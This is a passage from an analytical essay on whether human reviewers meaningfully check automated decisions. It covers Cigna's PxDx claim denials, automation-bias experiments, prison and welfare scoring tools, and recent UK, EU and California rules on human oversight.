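A better defence is that PxDx only applies rules that people have already written. Under the ICO's distinction, it would then resemble the shop's payment system that rejects a type of card. Cigna says its coverage policies are based on scientific research. The medical judgement would therefore lie in the policies, and having a doctor reread every claim would mostly add expense. Muney made a similar argument about the cost of hiring more doctors.

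This is reasonable for a claim with a mistyped code. It is less reasonable when the question is whether a particular patient needed a test, because the insurer can learn very little about the patient from two codes. It could not learn from them why van Terheyden's doctor had suspected a deficiency. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims marked for denial lacked even basic information such as race and gender.

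### Why a doctor had to sign

The insurance laws and regulations of many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Without this requirement, Cigna could have treated PxDx purely as a way to apply fixed rules and sent the letters without a doctor's name. Regulators told ProPublica that they expected the reviewing doctors to examine patient records and use their expertise.

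Cigna compared PxDx to the checks run by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. According to ProPublica, however, Medicare's automatic system refuses claims for administrative reasons, such as a wrong code, and does not reject payment on medical grounds. Cigna's letters gave a medical reason, that the patient did not need the test, so the company relied on the doctor's signature to present the denial as lawful.

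In Europe, a decision falls outside Article 22 if a person is really involved in making it, while the American rules required a doctor to be involved in the denial. Both give a company a reason to obtain a signature even if it doesn't want anyone's judgement.

Some people at Cigna thought the programme "might fall into a legal gray zone", according to a former executive who helped conceive it, but the legal department approved it. After ProPublica described the system to the Maryland Insurance Administration, the state regulator wrote that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software" would find it difficult to comply with a state law that requires them to be objective and flexible in each case.

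### The doctors and the four conditions

Cigna disputes that its doctors rubber-stamped denials. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, the company says a medical director could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

Even on this account, the doctors had little *information*. They saw the policy and much the same material that the software used. That might be enough to notice that the software had misapplied the policy, but to discover that the policy suited a particular patient badly, they would have needed the patient's records or a conversation with the treating doctor. Cigna said its medical directors were available for such conversations, but a treating doctor would presumably ask for one only after learning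 of the denial.

The evidence on time is more damaging. Cigna calls the 1.2-second average inaccurate but gives no other figure in the filing. A spreadsheet that ProPublica saw listed 121,000 PxDx cases for one medical director in the first two months of 2022, or about 60,000 a month, and former doctors said these were all denials. If she had spent 160 hours a month on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. At 1.2 seconds each, she would have needed only about 20 hours a month. The average could therefore be wrong and Cigna could still have given its doctors too little time. Cigna's best reply would be that the spreadsheet counted something other than individual denials, but the company did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

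Of the conditions, the doctors most clearly met *competence*. They were physicians, and one had been a medical director at Cigna for over 30 years. But a doctor who sees only codes, for seconds, has as little chance to use their training as the lending expert with the list of 300 names.

Their *authority* is harder to judge. Formally, they could refuse to approve a denial, and Cigna says they had no incentive to deny claims. But each month they received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report that Debby Day, another medical director, said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk being fired. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she said. Day was describing requests that included life-saving drugs, so this is only indirect evidence about PxDx. The override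 rate, meaning how often medical directors rejected a denial the software had prepared, would be more direct evidence, but Cigna has not given one in its public reply or in these filings.

Cigna also argues that patients could appeal, and that its doctors would reverse a denial if they received information showing that a test was necessary. A quick automatic check, followed by a proper review for anyone who objects, could be sensible for small bills, but Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. A letter signed by a doctor also gives patients the impression that the proper review has already happened, which may discourage them from appealing.

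### The lawsuits

In July 2023 several patients brought a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in a federal court in California. They argued that their health plans promised a decision by a medical director and that software had made it instead. Cigna answered that its doctors used the software, so a medical director had decided.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument on 31 March 2025, holding that it conflicted with the plain language of the plan. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) quotes his ruling, which described Cigna as arguing that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On the judge's reading, a person named in a rule as the decision-maker has to do more than approve the result.

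The ruling decided only whether the plaintiffs had stated plausible legal claims, not what Cigna's doctors had done. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. The surviving claims were for unfair competition under California law and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a plan in its members' interests. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* explains that a successful fiduciary claim could change how Cigna handles claims, a different remedy from paying the refused bills.

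Three of the six plaintiffs dropped out at this point, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, reports that a Cigna medical officer had stated in an affidavit that PxDx did not deny their claims. The patients called this speculative but had no evidence against it. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, other insurers have also denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and proving otherwise can be difficult. The California patients had to show that the software was involved even though Cigna had the records, whereas the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had required Uber itself to show that people were involved in its decisions.

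By August 2026 only two plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a class of patients. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027, so neither side's account of the 1.2 seconds had yet been tested at trial. The lawyers were sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut, which Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) lists as filed in November 2023.

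### Laws that reserve denials to a clinician

California already had a statute on who may refuse care, section 1367.01(e) of its Health and Safety Code, which the plaintiffs read as requiring licensed physicians, "not computers", to decide what is medically necessary. If such a law requires nothing more, an insurer can claim to have complied by pointing to a licensed physician's signature.

The state legislature went further with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. It forbids insurers to let artificial intelligence, an algorithm or any other software tool deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Because the law covers any software tool, Cigna could not avoid it by objecting to the word "algorithm". A licensed clinician competent in the medical issue must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

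SB 1120 therefore regulates the reviewer's competence and the information reviewed, as well as who signs. A doctor who saw only two codes and a coverage policy would struggle to comply. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so an insurer could attach the full medical record to every claim and still expect a signature within seconds. A regulator would have to compare the number of denials with the hours worked, as ProPublica's spreadsheet made possible, to find out whether anybody had read the records.

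Other states may adopt similar rules. The insurance broker NFP reported in April 2025 that several legislatures were considering bills on AI in coverage decisions. Some older laws also set standards for the review itself. Maryland's requires flexibility, for example, and California's requires insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Cigna used PxDx for more than a decade while such rules existed, which suggests that better-worded rules will achieve little unless somebody inspects the reviews.

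### Who faced consequences

Officials responded to the report. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that California's insurance department was coordinating an investigation with other states, and that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House committee responsible for health, wrote to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals against PxDx decisions. That rate alone does not show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty.

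Cigna has had to defend itself in court and in the press, which counts as a consequence in Bovens's sense, but no court has yet ordered it to pay or to change the process. The executives who designed and approved PxDx do not seem to have faced any formal sanction. ProPublica published the names and denial totals of three medical directors, so some of the public blame fell on the people who had signed. They could have objected, but they had not designed the process or chosen how little of each case they would see.

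## How well people check machine decisions: experiments and field counts

Even if Cigna published its doctors' override rate, the figure would not show how many wrong denials the doctors let through, because nobody knows how many wrong denials there were. In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which of the machine's outputs will be wrong, then count how many errors people catch.

### Students and a faulty flight aid

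The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, and said that the gauges and map were always right.

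The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and almost a quarter followed all six.

This is automation bias, and the students showed it even though they underestimated the aid. They guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Still, students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Those who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the task.

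The experiment also supports using the aid. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to 84. An airline or bank that counted only total errors would keep the aid. But students with the aid did better on the events it announced correctly and worse on those it missed. A person whose case a machine gets wrong may therefore be worse off with a reviewer who relies on the machine than with one who never had it.

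Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the result as a warning about cockpit design, but the participants were students earning course credit. They had no passengers or careers at stake, so the size of the effect may be different for people at work.

### Professionals who ignored the machine

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues.

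The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes as a test of work and decided how much of the proceeds of a loan to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model, a "generic" kind that took gender and nationality into account and a "fair" kind that did not. Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, with advice from a fair model, a generic model or no model. The researchers told the professionals which kind of model they had and paid them according to how well an applicant they had chosen had performed.

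The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice, and those who received advice earned no more than those who did not.

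The professionals very often rejected the models' advice, but the models' bias still affected their decisions. Without a model, they somewhat favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women.

However, the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones. Since the professionals earned more by picking good performers, the experiment gave them a reason to follow a model they knew to be discriminatory. But employers often create the same incentive. In the follow-up interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

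### Newer AI

Automation bias persists with newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they were told came from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI. The effect of effort matters for the bank clerk who had to justify in writing every name struck off the list of refusals.

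Language models add a difficulty because people now check long written answers as well as scores. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged the output of an AI they knew was usually, but not always, right. It concludes that giving them useful help is far from simple.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the problem gets worse as machines improve. People who oversee a very reliable system rarely practise the task or see an error, so their skill at catching errors declines. The remaining errors are also likely to be unusual ones, which take the most skill to catch. The argument rests on earlier automation research, which calls this pattern the irony of automation, and the paper gives no rate for the decline in skill.

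### Two field counts

Outside the laboratory, evidence usually comes from counting how often staff change the machine's recommendations. Polish job centres used their profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, the system scored each piece of information about an unemployed person from 0 to 8 and used the scores to decide what kinds of help that person could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the algorithm put 2% of people in the first of three profiles, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which gave very little access to training or job programmes.

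Staff rarely corrected these profiles. The warning in their handbook was one reason not to, and the interview form may have been another. HIIG notes that the form's question about the main obstacle to finding work looked open-ended but offered 22 fixed answers. If someone's real difficulty was not among them, the clerk had to notice this and be willing to defend a change.

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that an inmate will commit another crime. Staff interview the inmate and enter risk factors, a formula returns a risk level, and about a hundred employees known as validators confirm or change it. The result informs decisions about parole and temporary leave. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, an official in the justice department, as saying that the validators'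 decision matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". By that estimate, which he gave in an interview and which is not a published count, validators override the algorithm in 5% of cases or fewer.

The tool's forecasts are wrong much more often than that. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, examined what had happened to released inmates. The full version of the tool had failed to give a high-risk rating to 72% of those who returned to prison for a violent crime. It had given that rating to about 10% of the others. The auditors explain that the thresholds were set to avoid false alarms, which inevitably means missing more of the people who reoffend.

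A forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, since somebody with a one-in-ten chance of reoffending sometimes does. The validators may also have had no better information than the formula. Comparing the 72% with the 5% therefore doesn't show that they were inattentive. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, finds it about as accurate as human experts and somewhat more lenient. Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias and a cautious institutional culture have led staff to set aside their own judgement. If either of them were right, we would expect agreement in 95% of cases.

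It matters to the inmate which of them is right. AlgorithmWatch reports that appealing against the tool's output would be very difficult, because judges consider the decision to be the prison administration's.

### Why a low override rate proves little

A little algebra shows why the count is so uninformative. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Then:

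**Override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f***

The first term covers the useful overrides and the second covers the harmful ones. An organisation that counts its overrides knows only the sum, and very different combinations produce the same sum. Suppose that reviewers change 0.6% of outputs, or 60 in every 10,000. Any of these situations would fit:

| Machine's errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Overrides | Wrong decisions that go out |
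|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (*e* = 0.6%) | 60 (*d* = 100%) | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 600 (*e* = 6%) | 60 (*d* = 10%) | 0 | 60 | 540 |
| 0 | 0 | 60 (*f* = 0.6%) | 60 | 60 |

In the top row, the machine is excellent and its reviewers are perfect. In the middle row, the machine makes ten times as many errors and the reviewers miss nine out of ten of them. In the bottom row, the machine is flawless and the reviewers introduce all the errors. In all three cases, a minister could truthfully tell parliament that staff had reviewed every decision and changed 0.6% of them.

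The way to tell these cases apart is to do what Skitka did and plant errors. An organisation takes cases whose right answer it already knows, attaches a wrong output to some of them, and mixes them unmarked into the reviewers' normal work. The share of planted errors that reviewers reject is an estimate of *d*. Known cases with correct outputs give an estimate of *f* in the same way. The formula then yields the machine's error rate:

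***e* = (override rate − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)**

If reviewers catch 20 of 200 planted errors and never change a correct output, *d* is about 10%, and an override rate of 0.6% implies that the machine is wrong in about 6% of cases. With only 200 planted errors, *d* could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 15%, which puts *e* between about 4% and 9%. Even the lower figure would rule out the excellent machine in the top row.

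The planted errors must resemble the machine's real ones, because reviewers who spot a salary with three extra zeros may still miss a subtle mistake about someone's work history. The organisation must also remove the planted cases before they take effect, so that nobody loses a benefit because of a test. Reviewers who know about the practice may look harder, which makes the measurement a little less accurate but improves the review.

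Checking forecasts like RisCanvi's also requires recording what happened afterwards. Dribia recommends that the Catalan administration systematically collect data on reoffending, in prison and after release, so that it can regularly check the tool's accuracy.

### A thousand cases in a day

Time limits what even a good reviewer can catch. Someone who must check 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day has 28.8 seconds for each, with no breaks. That is much longer than the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna, but hardly enough to open a file and read a page. If 50 of the outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 20% of them, she corrects ten and signs the other 40.

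Giving every case five minutes would take about 83 hours of work a day, so the organisation would need more than ten reviewers instead of one. Alternatively, the one reviewer could spend ten seconds on each of 900 cases, leaving more than three minutes for each of the remaining 100. This would be sensible if she or the machine could tell which 100 needed the extra time, but an error that nobody suspected would get only ten seconds of review.

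Suppose this reviewer also changes 2% of the 950 correct outputs, perhaps because she distrusts a certain kind of applicant. That adds 19 new errors to the 40 she missed, so 59 wrong decisions go out, compared with 50 without her. Yet an inspector who took overrides as a sign of independent thought would rate her more highly, because her override rate has risen from 1% to 2.9%.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, which is less likely when the machine is more accurate. If the machine made only five errors in 1,000 decisions and the reviewer's habits stayed the same, she would correct one error and introduce about twenty. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they often are not. An organisation that thought a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful approval could let reviewers overturn only refusals, and accept some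 extra errors.

Many American judges see a score that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Ben Green (2021) reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that judges in several places frequently overrode recommendations to release people, which increased the number in detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Green's view, these overrides typically led to worse results.

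### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, uses this evidence in a broader criticism of laws that rely on human review. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 does, while others require that officials keep their discretion or that their involvement be "meaningful". He argues that all of them are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably, and that research contradicts it.

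He argues that human reviewers tend to disappoint even when they meet the usual conditions for meaningful review, not only when they rubber-stamp decisions. Reviewers with the authority to override the algorithm often override it in the wrong cases. Explanations of how the algorithm reached its result may lead them to trust it more even where it is wrong. Automation bias persists even when trainers tell them to verify the output.

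Green concludes that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes matters worse, because it gives officials and the public a reason to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. His example is a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in such tools but allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green also argues that requiring oversight shifts blame from the agency leaders who chose the system to the front-line employee who approved its output. He thinks that if an algorithm is too flawed to use without frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

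One reply is that the research is less damning than he suggests. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those nine had hired online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a stranger would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but expertise does not reliably prevent the bias. Radiologists at every level of experience have read mammograms less accurately when a decision-support system gave them wrong advice.

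Green mentions a more encouraging result from the field. Staff who screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use an algorithm that scores each family's risk, and they overrode many of its errors. They were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a mistaken score, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were working on real cases and had information besides the score. Their results show that a reviewer's *d* can be well above zero.

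Another reply is that oversight serves a purpose besides catching errors. *Better together* (2025), an article on the EU's AI rules, identifies the claim that human oversight creates accountability by assigning the task to a natural person. A refused applicant would then at least know whom to ask. But this effect worries Green, since the person assigned may be a clerk with 28.8 seconds. The reply succeeds only if the named person had some real control over the outcome or the choice of system.

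Green shows that reviewers often fail, but not that agencies would have rejected the same systems if no reviewer had been available. Robodebt, for example, went ahead after the government had removed the reviewers. It is hard to measure how far the presence of reviewers legitimates a system, and Green supports this half of his case with examples rather than data.

His proposal is easier to accept than his diagnosis. He would still allow human review, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The agency could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. A test with planted errors could supply the evidence on oversight, and an agency whose reviewers caught one error in ten would have to publish that result.

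### Remedies that researchers have tested

Some obvious remedies failed to reduce errors in a follow-up experiment with 144 students. Skitka gave some students a partner to help monitor the simulator, told some that they *must* verify the aid's instructions, and showed others the word "Verify" beside each instruction. The result for partners gives reason to doubt the safeguard offered by companies that, like Uber, rely on the agreement of two employees, although Uber's staff were investigating cases rather than watching gauges.

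Teaching the students about automation bias did help. Those who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. They still missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. The EU's AI Act relies partly on this kind of awareness. As *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets out, the Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias and to override the output. Skitka's result suggests that this awareness helps, though her trained students still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

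A more promising idea is to have reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the machine's. They can then compare the two, and a disagreement is hard to overlook. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, tested this sequence with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants estimated how likely a released prisoner was to return to prison, saw the tool's estimate, and could then revise their own. The revised predictions were slightly more accurate in every group, and people with relevant training, some of whom used RisCanvi at work, did better than online workers.

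The study is better evidence for consulting the tool than for judging first, because it measured how much people improved after they saw the score. Judging first also takes a reviewer as long as deciding each case without a machine, so the organisation loses most of the speed it wanted. It might use the method only for a random sample of cases.

Feedback might help too. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A reviewer whose first week included some known errors, with the answers revealed afterwards, might judge the machine more realistically than one who saw 500 correct outputs in a row.

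The remedy closest to the 1979 page is to make reviewers accountable, and the evidence for it is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights with automation failures. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said that they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards, when they compared the pilots' answers with their flying, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

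## How the legal rule has changed since 2024 in Britain, the EU and California

Green complained that laws rely on human review without evidence that it works. Since 2024, lawmakers in Britain, the EU and California have set out in more detail what a reviewer must be able to do. Britain has also made it easier for organisations to let software decide first and involve a person only if somebody objects, and the EU is considering a smaller change of the same kind.

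### Britain allows what it used to forbid

After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22 and its exceptions for contracts, laws and explicit consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which allow most fully automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The new articles took full effect on 5 February 2026. They do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

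According to the law firm Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles for business while keeping safeguards against unfairness and discrimination. *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes this change and a related one on reusing data to train AI as the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

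When software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must now:

1. give the person information about the decision,
2. let them make representations about it,
3. let them obtain human intervention, and
4. let them contest it.

If a British bank's software refused the student's loan under the old rule, she could argue that the bank had no right to leave the decision to software, because a clerk could have made it. She can no longer argue this. The bank now needs only the kind of legal ground it needs for any other use of her data, and her protection begins after the software has refused her. She may end up no worse off if she knows her rights and has the patience to use them. But a safeguard that starts with an objection doesn't help people who never object, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

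The stricter rule still applies to especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Software alone may not make a significant decision based even partly on such data, with two exceptions. The first is when the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data involved. The second is when there is a substantial public interest in using the data and the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The Act also bars fully automated decisions that rely on a new legal ground called recognised legitimate interests. This ground covers purposes such as preventing crime, for which an organisation does not have to weigh its own interests against those of the person concerned.

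### When involvement is meaningful

The Act treats a decision as fully automated unless a person had a meaningful part in making it. European regulators had said much the same in 2018, but in guidelines that did not bind the courts. A British company can no longer argue that a decision was not "solely" automated because a clerk initialled it.

However, the Act does not define "meaningful". The only factor it says must be considered is the extent to which profiling produced the decision. It does not mention information, competence, time or authority. The ICO supplied much of this detail in the draft guidance it opened for consultation on 31 March 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises London's councils that a review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent" and more than a token gesture.

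Ministers can also make regulations, with parliament's approval, declaring that cases of a specified type do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. They could rule, for example, that a clerk who approves 300 refusals in an hour is not meaningfully involved, and a later minister could use the same power to rule the opposite.

One helpful effect of the reform may be that some British companies admit when software made a decision. Under a ban, a company that wants to automate has a strong reason to pretend that a person decided, since otherwise it may be breaking the law. Once the law permits automation, pretending only spares the company from having to provide the four safeguards, so British companies have less to gain from a rubber stamp than European ones.

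The Act has separate rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as avoiding prejudice to an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect who doesn't know about the decision therefore gets a human review without having to ask for one, unlike the refused borrower.

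The test is much looser for the intelligence services. A decision is "entirely" automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it, and the same would apply to the clerk with the 300 names.

### The EU considers loosening Article 22

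In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to several EU laws on data and technology. One amendment would have rewritten the start of Article 22. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision unless one of three exceptions applies. The Commission's version, quoted in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), turns these exceptions into the only conditions under which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing". It also adds that a decision can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

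The Commission said it wanted legal certainty, and the existing contract exception is awkward. If "necessary" means that no person could do the job, hardly anyone can use the exception. A phone company, for example, could always employ people to read applications for a €10-a-month contract. A customer who applies at midnight may also prefer an answer within seconds, with a person available if the answer is no. The customer would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

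Critics objected to both changes. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argued that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, accused the Commission of moving away from the general ban.

This first change makes no logical difference, because "allowed only if" forbids exactly the same decisions as "forbidden unless". It could still influence judges, who tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read conditions for a permission more generously.

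The change to the contract exception matters more. EDRi (2026) warned that it would significantly expand companies' discretion, and it is hard to see what "necessary" would still rule out. Under the Commission's explanatory text, a company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* methods, so it no longer has to compare them with a human decision. A bank could satisfy this test by choosing a scoring system that uses less data, without explaining why no person reviewed the application.

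The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the amendment from its draft compromise in February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) urged it to reject any reopening of the question. But by 22 June a version of the amendment was back. The draft mandate in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps the wording "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, which answers the first objection. It does not answer the second, because its explanatory text still says that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take.

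Governments were due to approve the Council's position at the end of June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to the Czech trade association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. The governments agreed on a position on 21 October. It keeps the existing definition of personal data and changes the rules on AI training and cookies, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. If it also keeps the June wording on Article 22, the governments now support a milder version of the Commission's proposal.

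In late October, the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position, so negotiations could not begin. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions that the civil liberties committee had proposed earlier. National leaders had asked for a deal before the end of the year. In early December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applied as written in 2016.

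The package would also change people's right under the GDPR to ask an organisation what data it holds about them, which could matter as much to those who want to challenge a decision. OQ's case against SCHUFA began with such a request. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse this right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". That might include a driver who wants the data to fight a dismissal. The Council's June draft instead requires the company to demonstrate an "abusive intention", although its examples of abuse include exercising a right with the intention of adversely affecting a court case. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found that the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data protection rights.

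### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not require a person to make any particular decision. For systems it classes as high-risk, including many that score borrowers, select job applicants or assess claims for public benefits, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
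- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output, and
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These duties fall first on the company that builds the system. Another article requires the organisation using it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together the two articles cover three of the four conditions of meaningful review fairly well. Neither sets a minimum time per case, though an employer that allowed only twelve seconds would find it hard to argue that it was supporting its overseers.

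Article 14 mostly describes what the overseer must be able to do. A bank could buy a system with clear explanations and a working override button, train its staff properly, and still find that they approve everything the system recommends. For most systems, the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, which is the evidence Green wanted before an agency relied on human oversight.

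The EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation may prevent more errors than the arrangement in Skitka's experiment, where having a partner at the same simulator did not reduce them.

The Act also covers only AI, which it defines to exclude software that just carries out rules written entirely by people. This leaves out some of the systems that have done the most harm. Robodebt's averaging and Cigna's matching of codes would probably fall outside the Act, although it would treat the questions they decided as sensitive if a trained model had been used.

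Companies were supposed to comply with the rules for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but a separate part of the omnibus package postponed this date. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to MediaLaws' *digital omnibus legislative tracker*, and the European Parliament approved it in June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

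The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. There was a practical case for delay, because the technical standards on how to comply were late. But for another sixteen months, a bank in the EU can, without breaching Article 14, use a scoring system whose design makes it almost impossible to oversee.

### Suspensions and dismissals on work platforms

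The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, comes closer to the 1979 page than any other law discussed here. It covers people who get their work through companies like Uber, including the self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that would do the worker equivalent harm. This applies even if the worker consents to an automated decision or one is necessary for the contract.

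This rule would clearly cover Uber's temporary blocks for suspected fraud. A later investigation in Kraków would not satisfy it, because a person has to make the decision to suspend. A platform may reasonably need to stop a dangerous driver at once, even at three in the morning, but it would then need staff on duty, an expense the directive deliberately imposes.

The directive does not specify how much thought "taking" a decision requires. A platform could argue, as Cigna did in California, that a person decides whenever a person presses the button. Courts would then have to consider whether to reject that argument, as Judge Drozd did.

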